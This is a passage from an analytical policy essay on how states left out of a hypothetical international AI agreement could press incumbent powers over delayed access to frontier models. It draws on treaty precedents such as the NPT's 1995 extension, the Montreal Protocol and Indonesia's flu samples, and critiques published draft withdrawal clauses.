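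For a country with hardly any chips, r might be 0.01. If its chance of leaving were again 0.2, this would add only 0.2% to the risk of disaster, and delay would be ten times as dangerous. But if forty such countries left together and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one exit led to disaster would be about 33%. A 0.2 chance of a joint exit would then add more than 6%. The risks would not really be independent, though. A rogue developer needs only one country to hide in, so the fortieth exit may add very little, but the extra strain on monitoring could make each country more dangerous than if it left alone.

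The hardest number to estimate is w. Excluded states will say that delay is encouraging secret projects and weakening the agreement, while the incumbents will say that it is keeping a dangerous model out of the wrong hands. If the incumbents are right, w could be negative, in which case leaving could never be justified as the safer choice.

The calculation also leaves out effects other than safety, such as the patients a better model might help to treat. A state that leaves keeps the freedom it gains but shares the risk of disaster with the rest of the world, so it may leave even when, by the formula, it should stay. The incumbents may delay for too long for the same reason, since they keep the benefits of delay but share its dangers.

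### Threatening and leaving

A threat to leave doesn't remove any inspectors, and it might end the delay. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas left threats out of their survival study because they expect threats to work differently from exits, often as a way to start negotiations.

In the example, when r was 0.05, a 0.2 chance of exit carried a 1% risk, less than the 2% from delay. Once the state has left, the risk from exit rises to 5%. A state can therefore reasonably accept some chance of an exit that would be a mistake to carry out. This is a problem for an excluded state that cares about safety, because the incumbents may realize that leaving would be a mistake and stop believing the threat.

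Suppose that after a threat there is a 50% chance that the incumbents deliver access, a 20% chance that the state leaves and a 30% chance that it backs down and the delay continues. Suppose also that, compared with on-time delivery, leaving raises the chance of disaster by r = 0.05 and continued delay raises it by w = 0.02. With the threat, the added risk is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 1.6%. Without it, the delay would continue and the added risk would be 2%, so the threat makes everyone slightly safer. If r is 0.3 instead, the added risk with the threat is 6.6%.

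Now suppose the incumbents were right to wait, and delay was lowering the chance of disaster by 1%. If r is 0.05, the threat turns that reduction into an increase of 0.7%. Part of the damage comes from the exit that might follow, and part comes from the threat succeeding, because half the time the incumbents give in and release a model they should have withheld. Incumbents facing a deadline might also cut short their tests of whether the model was safe.

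Preparing a threat to leave can be dangerous too. A state that wants the incumbents to believe it could manage alone may stockpile chips or build a larger data centre. This extra computing capacity would make its exit more likely to end in disaster, and the state would still have it if it stayed.

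## What can excluded states do short of leaving?

An excluded state that considers leaving too dangerous or too expensive has other ways to pressure the incumbents to stop delaying. It may be able to refuse to renew the agreement, invoke a clause that eases its own duties, withhold something the incumbents need, or build a rival forum with other excluded states. Governments negotiated a right to ease their duties in the ozone treaty, and they have tried versions of the other three options.

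### Refusing to renew: the NPT in 1995

The NPT was not originally permanent. Article X.2 called for a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force, where a majority of the parties would extend it either indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods". States unhappy with progress on disarmament could therefore vote for a limited extension and ask for more progress before the next vote. They would not have to leave or show that anything had jeopardised their supreme interests.

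When the conference opened in April 1995, these states disagreed about whether to do this. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that Western states were united behind indefinite extension, while non-aligned states were divided but wanted much more disarmament than the nuclear-weapon states were offering. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes the fear that a permanent treaty would let the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals forever without accountability.

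South Africa's position mattered a good deal. According to Pretorius and Sauer, its diplomats were working on a proposal for limited extension until about two weeks before the conference. A commission led by the American and South African vice-presidents, Al Gore and Thabo Mbeki, then helped to move the country towards supporting indefinite extension in exchange for a package of promises.

By then the supporters of a limited extension probably could not have won a vote. The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Final Document* (1995) lists 111 sponsors of a Canadian draft for indefinite extension. An Indonesian draft for successive 25-year periods had 14. Rauf and Johnson put the number of parties at 178, so 90 votes would have been a majority.

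But the dissatisfied states could still block a consensus, which Kimball and Rydell say the parties wanted for such an important decision. Indonesia and South Africa used this desire for consensus to get the package. The conference then agreed, without voting, that a majority supported indefinite extension.

### What the promises were worth

Besides the test ban deadline and the promised cuts in arsenals, the package called for an early ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. Countries exporting nuclear technology would require buyers to accept full IAEA safeguards. Preparatory meetings before each review conference would give members more chances to complain about broken promises. A separate resolution supported a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Arab states say they accepted the extension because of this resolution, according to UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review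 and Extension Conference adopts resolution*.

Governments finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has not taken effect because nine states, by Kimball's count, have failed to ratify it. There is still no treaty on nuclear material, and the Geneva conference that was supposed to negotiate one has been deadlocked since the mid-1990s. Many exporters ignored the safeguards rule after the American deal with India. The Middle East resolution remains unimplemented, according to *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension*, from the Russian think tank PIR Center.

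The United States and Russia cut their arsenals, but their last treaty limiting them expired in February 2026, and UN News (2026) reported that they were not negotiating a replacement. That April, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that all the nuclear-weapon states were starting to increase their capabilities, according to The Straits Times' *Crunch nuclear proliferation meeting at UN amid raging global wars*. An opinion article from InDepthNews (2026) says the draft conclusions of that spring's NPT conference no longer included a sentence saying that the treaty's indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons.

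Only the extension was legally binding. Iran's ambassador called the result a "conditional indefinite extension", according to the Acronym Institute, and the conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, later took a similar view. Rauf and Johnson describe the decisions as "interlinked but not conditional". The text supports their reading, because it has no provision for what happens if the nuclear-weapon states break their promises.

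Pretorius and Sauer think the non-nuclear states gave up an important source of leverage. They are probably right, though it is hard to say how much the leverage was worth. Under Indonesia's plan the next decision would have come in 2020, and the nuclear-weapon states might have tried harder to show progress by then. But they might also have guessed that most members would never let the treaty lapse, because those members valued their neighbours' restraint.

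### A renewal date for the forty

Suppose the AI agreement expired after five years unless a majority of its 42 parties renewed it. A majority would be 22, so the two incumbents would need the support of 20 of the 40 excluded states. At the invented cost of 6 per state, winning them over would cost 120, compared with 96 for blocking a threshold pledge of 25. If renewal failed, all the duties would end on the same day, so no state would have to leave first.

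Letting the agreement expire would also release the incumbents from their limits and remove inspectors from every country, so threatening to do it could fail for the same reason as threatening to leave. The forty might do better to offer only a one-year extension. They would still benefit from one another's restraint, and the incumbents would know they faced another vote soon. A state could carry out this threat without hurting itself much, so incumbents would have more reason to believe it.

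A drawback of frequent votes is that developers might buy chips or plan large training runs in case the next vote failed. The rule for a tied or cancelled vote would also matter. If the agreement continued unless a majority ended it, the incumbents could wait for the forty to disagree among themselves, as the non-aligned states did in 1995.

### Making duties conditional: the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol requires countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 5 gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals per person ten extra years to comply. India and China still stayed out at first, partly because the substitutes were expensive. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs. They also added to Article 5 that these countries' implementation of the controls would depend on others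 providing finance and technology.

Article 5, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, also lets such a country notify the secretariat at any time that it has taken "all practicable steps" but cannot carry out some or all of its phase-out duties because of inadequate finance or technology transfer. The secretariat immediately sends the notification to the other parties, which consider it at their next meeting and decide what to do.

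Until that meeting, nobody can use the protocol's non-compliance procedure against the country, and the meeting may extend this protection. Normally another party can start the procedure by sending the secretariat a written complaint with evidence. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* requires the secretariat to forward the complaint to the accused country within two weeks. A committee of ten parties then looks for a solution and reports to the full meeting, which can offer help, issue a warning or suspend some of the country's rights.

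The protection stops the procedure but does not cancel the duty to phase out the chemicals. Its automatic part is short because the parties meet about once a year. If they cannot reach consensus on what to do next, they need a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries covered by Article 5 and the other parties. Donors can therefore block an extension, but they cannot prevent the first notification.

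No developing country appears to have formally used this right. It may have worked as a deterrent, because donors knew that countries could publicly blame them for missed targets. But donors also had their own reasons to pay, since they wanted to protect the ozone layer and some of their companies sold the substitutes. Developing countries could also report difficulties under the ordinary procedure, which usually led to help before punishment. As with threats to withdraw, the lack of use alone does not show whether the clause was powerful or unnecessary.

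### Which AI duties could depend on access?

The forty could not simply copy Article 5 of the ozone treaty, which protects countries that are unable to comply. A country may need money and new equipment before it can stop using an ozone-destroying chemical, but it can stay below a training limit without having a frontier model. The forty would want a clause that protects states that can comply but have not received what the incumbents promised in return.

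Some AI duties might fit the original wording. Without a better model, a poor country could be unable to protect its data centres from hackers, and without foreign expertise it could be unable to check how customers use its chips. For the other duties, the agreement would need an explicit clause reducing what excluded states owe when access deadlines are missed.

The effects would depend heavily on which duties those were. If the forty could stop contributing to the inspection agency's budget, the incumbents would have to pay more or accept fewer inspections. If they could ignore the training limit, a state with large data centres might build the kind of model the agreement is meant to prevent. A sensible clause would probably relax payments and paperwork first and keep the training limit in place, though this would put less pressure on the incumbents.

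The voting rule would also need to change. If extending the protection required separate majorities of the forty and of the two incumbents, either incumbent could block it, because a majority of two is both. The forty should ask for protection that continues until the incumbents deliver access or both groups agree to end it.

### Withholding cooperation: Indonesia's influenza samples

In early 2007 Indonesia announced that it had stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). Countries had shared influenza samples through the WHO's network for decades without asking for payment. The laboratories used the samples to track changes in the virus and prepare strains for companies to make into vaccines.

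Indonesia had more known human deaths from H5N1 than any other country. Its government expected rich countries to buy most of any vaccine, and Indonesians to be unable to afford the rest. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected in particular that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without the government's permission. In February Indonesia signed a preliminary agreement with the American company Baxter to cooperate on vaccines, which suggested that it might get a better deal by bargaining with companies directly.

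After talks in Jakarta in March, Indonesia said it would resume sharing, but it sent few samples over the following months. In May the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's members make decisions, asked the organisation to create a vaccine stockpile and work on new terms for sharing viruses. The 2009 swine flu pandemic strengthened the complaint during the negotiations, because rich countries had reserved much of the early vaccine supply. The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, after four years of negotiations.

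Under the framework, a company outside the laboratory network that wants samples of potentially pandemic influenza must sign a contract with the WHO. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs has to accept at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it is produced
- reserve at least 10% of that vaccine for the WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments
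- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on favourable terms
- grant the WHO free licences that it can pass on to such manufacturers

The WHO can negotiate each of the two vaccine percentages between 5% and 20%. Companies that use the network also pay half of its annual running costs. Their combined share was about $28 million when the framework began.

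Indonesia did not get its own guaranteed share of vaccine. The WHO decides where donated doses go, and the framework does not cover seasonal influenza. No influenza pandemic has tested the contracts, so it is uncertain whether a government would let its factories export vaccine while its own citizens were waiting. Still, the contracts were a real change, because companies had previously used the samples without owing anything. Indonesia's refusal probably started the negotiations, though other developing countries supported its complaint and the 2009 pandemic helped.

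The refusal was dangerous. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and scientists feared that it might start spreading easily between humans. Without recent samples, they could have missed such a change or prepared a vaccine that matched the virus poorly. Indonesians would have been among the first victims of a pandemic. Fortunately, none began during those years.

### What could the forty withhold?

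Indonesia had something laboratories could not get elsewhere, because the strains infecting its people circulated mostly there. Few excluded states would have an equivalent in AI, but a country whose power stations had been attacked with a new model might hold evidence the model's developer needed. Several countries together could withhold reports of such attacks, or refuse to help test models in languages that the incumbents' companies understand poorly.

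The forty would put themselves and others at some risk by withholding this information. A developer that never heard about an attack could not fix the model before someone used the same attack against another country. Refusing routine inspections could be even more dangerous, and Iran's experience suggests that a state that refuses them early will have less to threaten with later. It would be safer to withhold money, staff for the inspection agency or support for the incumbents in unrelated negotiations.

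The forty would also be in a different legal position from Indonesia. Countries had shared influenza samples mostly by custom, and they disagreed about whether the WHO's health regulations required it. If the AI agreement made incident reports or inspections compulsory, refusing them would be a breach unless the forty could lawfully suspend those duties. When they negotiate, the forty may want to keep some useful cooperation voluntary so that they can stop it without breaking the agreement.

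### Building a rival forum: the nuclear ban treaty

The five nuclear-weapon states could block decisions at NPT review conferences, and most other members did not want to leave the treaty. In 2010 the discontented members got the review conference to express concern about the humanitarian consequences of using nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then held conferences on the subject, each attended by 120 to 150 states. Pretorius and Sauer report that the nuclear-weapon states boycotted the first two, apparently expecting the effort to fade. Their absence made it easier for the others to discuss a ban.

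The supporters took their proposal to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could authorise negotiations without the nuclear-armed states' consent. They adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, the treaty also bans members from letting others deploy nuclear weapons on their territory and requires them to help people harmed by nuclear testing or use.

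The ban showed that states without nuclear weapons could make nuclear law without waiting for those that had them. Pretorius and Sauer call this "a form of exit without exiting", since the ban's supporters rejected the NPT's hierarchy but remained members. Before the ban took effect, the United States pressed countries to withdraw their support, so it evidently thought the ban could do at least some harm.

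No nuclear-armed state has joined, however. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reports that the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, well short of the 122 states that voted for it. Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states planned to attend, and that the treaty's scientific advisers expect actual or possible growth in almost all nine arsenals. The treaty may have strengthened opposition to nuclear weapons but has not yet visibly reduced their number.

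Participants at the 2026 conference affirmed that the nuclear ban treaty complements the NPT, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. That position avoids the harm of mass withdrawal, but it also reassures the nuclear-weapon states that the NPT's other members will probably stay.

### Could an AI forum do more?

A forum of forty excluded states could let its members share chips, adapt open-weight models and buy services together. The nuclear ban cannot give its members disarmament in this way, because none of them has nuclear weapons to give up. The forum would replace only part of the promised access, because forty states with few chips could run smaller models together but not train a frontier one.

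The forum could also publish a common list of missed deadlines and coordinate votes on renewal. Governments could organise a threshold pledge more easily if their officials already met regularly. But the forum should keep the agreement's safety rules. If it offered looser rules to attract members, foreign developers might move to its member states, and the incumbents would have a good excuse for withholding access.

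### Comparing the alternatives with withdrawal

The comparison below assumes the AI agreement has an NPT-style withdrawal clause with three months' notice. The ratings are judgments based on these few cases.

| Method | Speed | Reversibility | Cost to the states using it | Pressure on incumbents | Danger to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Three months | Easy during the notice period, harder afterwards | Lost trade, reputation and claim to future access | High if important states or a large group leave | High if a leaver is close to the frontier |
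| Refusing long renewal | Slow, unless the expiry date is near | Easy after a short extension, hard after a lapse | Low for a short extension, high for a lapse | High near the expiry date | Low for a short extension, very high for a lapse |
| Conditional duties | Immediate after a missed deadline, if the text says so | Easy | Low | Depends on which duties are relaxed | High if the training limit is relaxed, otherwise modest |
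| Withholding cooperation | Immediate | Easy, but lost time may matter | Possible breach and less protection at home | High only if incumbents have no substitute | Potentially high |
| Rival forum | Usually years | Fairly easy | Money and diplomatic effort | Low at first | Low if it keeps the safety rules |

Conditional duties look like the forty's best response to a first missed deadline. These states could reduce their payments without removing an inspector or giving up their claim to access. If the delay continued, they could offer only a short renewal when the agreement came up for a vote. They could still withdraw later, and incumbents might take that threat more seriously after the forty had used a milder sanction.

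But the forty need to write conditional duties and an expiry date into the treaty at the start, because the incumbents have little reason to agree to either once the forty have accepted the limits. Excluded states can set up a rival forum without permission, though this is slow. They can also withhold cooperation that they give voluntarily, but this works only if that cooperation is valuable. If the treaty contains no renewal vote or conditional duties, withdrawal may be the main sanction for most excluded states.

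## How could a withdrawal clause be written to punish delay?

If withdrawal is the main sanction most excluded states have, a lot depends on how long they must wait to leave and what they must give up. Governments would settle both when they negotiated the treaty, before anyone knew whether the incumbents would provide the promised access. Two published proposals for an AI agreement include withdrawal terms, but neither promises access to frontier models. Their terms therefore show how hard it would be to leave, but not how a clause could respond to a broken promise.

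### MIRI's Article XV

The more detailed proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of all sizeable groups of AI chips. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement and could amend it without the other parties' consent.

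Article XV of this draft copies the NPT's supreme-interests wording but sets twelve months' notice instead of three. It also drops the NPT's requirement to explain the withdrawal to the other parties and the Security Council, so a departing state only has to notify the agreement's technical body. The forty would avoid an argument about whether their reasons were good enough, but they would also lose a formal occasion to blame the incumbents.

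The harder terms apply during the notice year, when the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must permanently disable its covered chips and chipmaking equipment, or send them abroad under control that the Executive Council approves. The rule covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. MIRI's *Summary* estimates that this much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025 and compares it to what a well-funded university laboratory has. A state would leave with almost no capacity to train large models, even if it had bought its chips before joining.

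Article XII would still apply to a country after it left. The article lets parties take "Protective Actions" against any country, member or not, if there is credible evidence that the country is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Parties are supposed to try sanctions and similar measures first, except in emergencies.

An earlier version of Article XV, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has the same notice period and the same rule on chips. But in that version an international agency would receive the notice and approve who got control of the chips. In the latest version the Executive Council gives that approval. This matters to an excluded state because the two governments that had withheld its access would also decide where its chips went.

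Under these terms, the forty's threat would hardly work. In the earlier example, a state gained 4 from being free to train what it liked and lost 3 in trade and reputation. Without chips, it would gain almost nothing, still lose the 3, and also lose the everyday use of its chips. The incumbents would also have little to fear from its departure. Even threatening to leave could hurt a state, because the Council must unanimously approve sales of chipmaking equipment between members and must consider the risk that the buyer will withdraw. A country that signed the forty's joint letter might lose those imports before it had given notice.

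Scher and colleagues make the barriers high because they worry that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others would follow. If they are right about the danger, even a state with a fair complaint should not be able to leave with its chips. But their clause does not distinguish between a state that wants to build superintelligence and one leaving because of a broken promise.

The incumbents would face the same rules on paper. If the United States left, it would have to disable or send away a large share of the world's AI chips. It is hard to imagine a government doing this if it was leaving to build more powerful AI. The United States would also keep its seat on the Executive Council until its notice ran out, and according to MIRI, council members can veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries would be reluctant to bomb its data centres because it has nuclear weapons.

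Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to exit are difficult in practice, but mention some stronger ones. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would shut them down permanently, or move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement. The switches would deter the incumbents from betraying each other but would not help the forty get access.

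### Four months' notice

Lennart Finke makes the other proposal in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He imagines NATO's members and China agreeing to limit the computing power used in training, while some less capable countries stay out. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

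He bases the four-month notice period on how long it takes to build a data centre. Suppose a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is twelve months, but one frontier facility took only about four. Members should be able to free themselves from the limit before the outsider catches up, so the notice period should be no longer than four months.

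This reasoning assumes that the departing state already has the chips and buildings it needs. An American company could start a large training run soon after the notice period ended, whereas most excluded states would only be starting to build. Finke doesn't require a departing state to give up anything, and he thinks the great powers would comply mainly out of concern for their reputation. A state that already has chips and buildings would therefore find it fairly easy to leave.

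Finke's terms are still much better for an excluded state than MIRI's. It would keep its chips, so its threat would be about as credible as in the earlier example, and the incumbents would have four months to respond. The five-year limit might also give it leverage, because Finke's main version seems to require every party to agree on the conditions for the next phase, which would let one excluded state hold out for access. But he suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide instead, and if that group consisted of the incumbents, the forty would lose this leverage.

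Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. He points to disputes over the clauses in the NPT (whose notice period is three months, not the six he gives) and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. The naval treaty is an odd example because it did have an exit. Any party could end it for everyone from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan gave notice in 1934.

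Without the clause, the forty would probably have no right to leave before the five years were up, however late the access was. This would happen when the agreement had been most successful at getting countries to join. The incumbents would be equally bound by law, but they would already have the best models.

### Notice periods and insurance

Four months is a fairly short notice period for international agreements in general. Finke puts it at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Among arms control treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and New START have three months, the original START treaty had six, and the 2017 nuclear ban treaty has twelve. A party to the nuclear ban that is involved in an armed conflict when its notice runs out also remains bound until the conflict ends.

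These figures show which notice periods governments have been willing to accept, not which length works best. A long notice period usually favors the side that is happy with the status quo, which during a delay would be the incumbents. But it also leaves more time to reach a deal. The United States got what it wanted from the postal union within a one-year notice period, and a government that needs months to arrange secure access could not do much in three months.

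A treaty may be more likely to have a withdrawal clause when some members can outvote others. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that withdrawal clauses were more common in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that need unanimity. They explain this as insurance. A state that can be outvoted asks for a way out before it joins, in case the majority later worsens the terms. For example, they say the Eastern European countries that joined the European Union demanded a right to leave after the existing members had given up most of their vetoes.

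To apply their model here, let θ be what a weak state gains by joining, compared with never having joined, and let x be the cost to it of a change that the stronger members then impose. Its gain falls to θ − x. If it can leave freely and return to a gain of 0, it will leave once x is greater than θ, so members that want to keep it must not let x exceed θ. The stronger members can foresee this and may hold back without anyone threatening to leave, so the clause may work even if nobody uses it, as with the ozone treaty's unused protection.

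Suppose θ is 5, including the promised access. With free exit, the incumbents could withhold benefits worth up to 5 before the state left. If leaving made the state worse off by 3, as it might under MIRI's terms, they could withhold up to 8. Free exit therefore keeps a state from ending up worse off than if it had never joined, but incumbents could still break most of their promise. A clause meant to secure the promised access has to do more than allow states to leave.

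The voting pattern fits the insurance explanation but does not prove it. Strong states may want a way out too, and Daßler and colleagues count even a rich country as weak if the others can outvote it. If the insurance explanation is right, the forty would need insurance badly under MIRI's draft, since they would have no vote on amendments. That draft makes leaving about as unattractive as possible. Some states might respond by not joining, and their best chance to demand better terms is before they sign.

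### Proposals to deter withdrawal from the NPT

Since North Korea left the NPT, most proposals have tried to make leaving harder. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections department at the time, objects in *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close The Next NPT Loophole* (2015) that a state can end its inspections by leaving the treaty. In *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* (2020), he accepts that nobody can take away the right to leave, and wants governments to discourage states from using it.

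In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Ford describes a plan to deter withdrawal mainly through the UN Security Council. The Council would pass a binding resolution in advance that applied to any country. The resolution would keep sensitive nuclear plants under inspection after a withdrawal and forbid the use of previously inspected material for weapons. It would also treat any notice of withdrawal as a threat to international peace, or at least any notice from a state already caught breaking the inspection rules. Countries that export nuclear technology would refuse to supply any country that had not accepted permanent inspections.

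These inspections could use an older type of IAEA agreement, which covers particular material and facilities and does not depend on membership of the NPT. Other treaties also have duties that outlast membership. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, continues to apply to existing investments for twenty years after a country leaves.

The UN Security Council has gone no further than Resolution 1887 of 2009, which encouraged suppliers to demand their material back and urged them to insist on lasting inspections. Christopher Ford, a former American official responsible for non-proliferation, doubts that it will do more, because he thinks Russia and China tolerate proliferation that mainly threatens the United States and its allies. He would instead have like-minded governments commit in advance to act against dangerous withdrawals, pass laws that impose sanctions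 automatically, and write supply contracts that require a departing state to return nuclear equipment. This last rule is milder than MIRI's, because it covers only what the state received from others.

Ford reports that many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, object to all of these measures. They already see the NPT as unequal, and they think making withdrawal harder would lock them into it while the nuclear-weapon states still hadn't disarmed. They object even when the penalties are limited to states caught cheating. Ford replies that these countries benefit a great deal from their neighbours' restraint. He concedes that it is unfair to change the terms of exit after states have joined, and that a country facing destruction might have good reason to leave.

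An AI agreement could avoid the first kind of unfairness by including the terms from the start. The larger objection is that Ford's penalties would still protect incumbents that had broken their word. The withdrawals he wants to deter include those by states that consider the treaty unfair and those by states that use withdrawal to bargain for benefits, and the forty would fit both descriptions.

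Even permanent inspection, the mildest of these proposals, would weaken the forty's threat. Suppose the incumbents would lose 20 units of value if an important state left, 12 of them because inspections there would end. If the inspectors stayed, the incumbents would lose only 8. They would still lose 6 by delivering access, so they should deliver only if they thought the chance of exit was above 75%, instead of 30%. Keeping the inspectors would also make a disaster less likely, so the forty would have to accept a weaker threat for the sake of safety unless other parts of the clause could make up for it.

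### A clause with two ways out

A withdrawal clause could make the terms of exit depend on whether the incumbents have kept their promise. A state leaving for any ordinary reason would face terms like MIRI's, with twelve months' notice and the loss of its large chip clusters. If the incumbents were late in granting access, a state could leave on easier terms. The clause below is based on the proposals above, but it is not a published draft and its numbers are invented.

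1. Within thirty days of an access date, a panel reports whether every excluded state has received the access described in an annex. The incumbents choose one member, the excluded states choose another, and the UN Secretary-General chooses the third. If the panel does not report in time, the date counts as missed.
2. The parties then have ninety days to negotiate. The incumbents can deliver late or agree on a new date with at least 25 of the forty.
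3. If that fails, each excluded state may send a notice of withdrawal to the treaty's secretariat, which keeps it secret. Once 25 have arrived, the secretariat publishes them and a six-month notice period begins for all of them on the same day. The incumbents may not cut existing supplies during this period.
4. States that leave this way keep their chips. The ordinary training limit no longer binds them, but inspectors stay under a separate agreement that each state signed when it joined, and check that nobody exceeds a higher emergency limit.
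5. If the panel certifies before the six months are over that all forty have received their access, every notice lapses automatically. Any later notice has to start from the beginning.

If access was due on 31 December, the panel would report by 30 January and the negotiations would end on 30 April. If 25 states then gave notice immediately, they could leave at the end of October, ten months after the missed date. That is slower than the three months under an NPT-style clause, but much faster than the Vienna Convention's dispute procedure, which can take two years or more.

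The panel's report would settle much of the legal argument if the clause stated that a certified missed date is an extraordinary event that jeopardises supreme interests. The incumbents could not then call the missed date a pretext or say that nothing had changed since the forty signed. Deciding whose fault the delay was could take years, but the panel would only have to decide whether the access had been provided.

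The automatic cancellation addresses an incumbent's worry that the forty will take the access and leave anyway. They could still leave later, but only by the ordinary route and without their large clusters. The rule against resuming an old notice also prevents North Korea's tactic of keeping one day of its notice period in reserve.

The threat to leave by the easier route is credible only if leaving that way is worth something to the state. Suppose the emergency limit halves the state's gain from freedom, from 4 to 2. If the state keeps its chips and leaves with others, its losses in trade and reputation might fall from 3 to 1. Leaving would then be worth 1, which is more than staying would be worth if a long delay had reduced that value to 0. The incumbents would lose less from each exit than under an NPT-style clause, because the inspectors would stay. But they would also have more reason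 to expect exits, because after 25 notices the states would leave unless someone acted to stop them.

The weakest part of the design is the emergency limit. It has to be high enough that leaving brings some freedom to train, but low enough to prevent a disaster. Scher and colleagues set their own limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a particularly dangerous model. If the safe level is no higher than the ordinary limit, the forty should get no extra freedom to train, and the pressure would have to come from withholding payments and other cooperation.

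### A false safety excuse

Suppose the incumbents miss the date and say that the new model is too dangerous to share. As written, the clause makes no exception for danger, so the panel would certify that the access had not arrived, and the forty could leave ten months later. That works well against a false excuse, but it would also punish incumbents who were telling the truth, and might push them into releasing a model they should have kept back.

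It would help to allow the incumbents a single six-month extension, but only if independent testers examined the model and confirmed a specific danger. The incumbents would also have to withhold the model from their own companies' customers and their closest allies, which would discourage false excuses. The testers could keep the details secret, as MIRI's technical body would when it tested models. If a false excuse fooled the testers, the incumbents would gain only six months.

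A real danger might last longer than that, so the annex could list substitutes that count as delivery, such as more chips for running older models or help finding weaknesses in hospital and power-station computers. Some of the forty would find these a poor replacement, but they would get something in return for their restraint while the model was withheld.

Incumbents could also meet the deadline with access of little value, such as a model too slow or expensive for any ministry to use. The annex would need to set a price, a minimum amount of use and a maximum age for the model. If it said only "meaningful access", the panel would soon be arguing over the kind of vague wording that has caused disputes under the NPT.

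### A member that changes sides

As with a threshold pledge of 25, the incumbents could block the exit by winning over 16 of the forty governments, at a cost of 6 each or 96 in all. Secrecy would make it harder to know which governments to approach, though the incumbents' intelligence agencies might find out. Secrecy would not suit a country whose parliament must approve a withdrawal, since the vote would probably be public.

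Suppose 30 states have published notices of withdrawal, and each may take its own back. If the clause still requires 25 notices on the last day, the incumbents can stop the whole exit by buying off only six states, at a cost of 36. If the notices are counted only once, when they reach the threshold, the other 24 states leave anyway, so buying off a member prevents only that member's exit.

But a state could also end up leaving with only two or three others, which the threshold was supposed to prevent. A second, lower threshold would limit this risk. If all the remaining notices lapsed once fewer than 15 were left, the incumbents would have to win over 16 of the 30 states. This would again cost 96, so waiting until the notices were public would save them nothing.

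The clause prevents the incumbents from cancelling everyone's notice by giving access to a few favoured countries, because cancellation requires delivery to all forty. It cannot stop a government from accepting something unrelated to AI in exchange for staying, and a poor country might reasonably choose a large aid package over better models.

### An incumbent that leaves first

An incumbent that didn't want to provide the promised access might withdraw before the clause could punish it. If it gave notice on the day it missed the access date, the twelve-month rule would keep it in the agreement until the end of December, two months after the forty could have left. The treaty should not give it the six-month safety extension after it gives notice, because the extension would let it leave before the forty could.

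The incumbent could also give notice a year before access was due and so leave the treaty by the day it had to deliver. The treaty could provide that the duty to deliver survives the incumbent's withdrawal, as investment protection does under the Energy Charter Treaty. It could also let the excluded states give notice as soon as the incumbent does, without waiting for a missed date. They would then at least not be the last states honouring a bargain the incumbent had abandoned.

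None of this would force the United States or China to hand anything over once it had decided to leave. The forty would be safer if they already had some of the promised access. MIRI's suggestion of putting AI infrastructure in third countries could help. If the incumbents had to place part of the promised computing power in excluded states from the first year, those states could keep it when an incumbent left, provided the incumbent could not switch the chips off. The incumbents would see that risk and would probably agree to this only for a small share of their chips.
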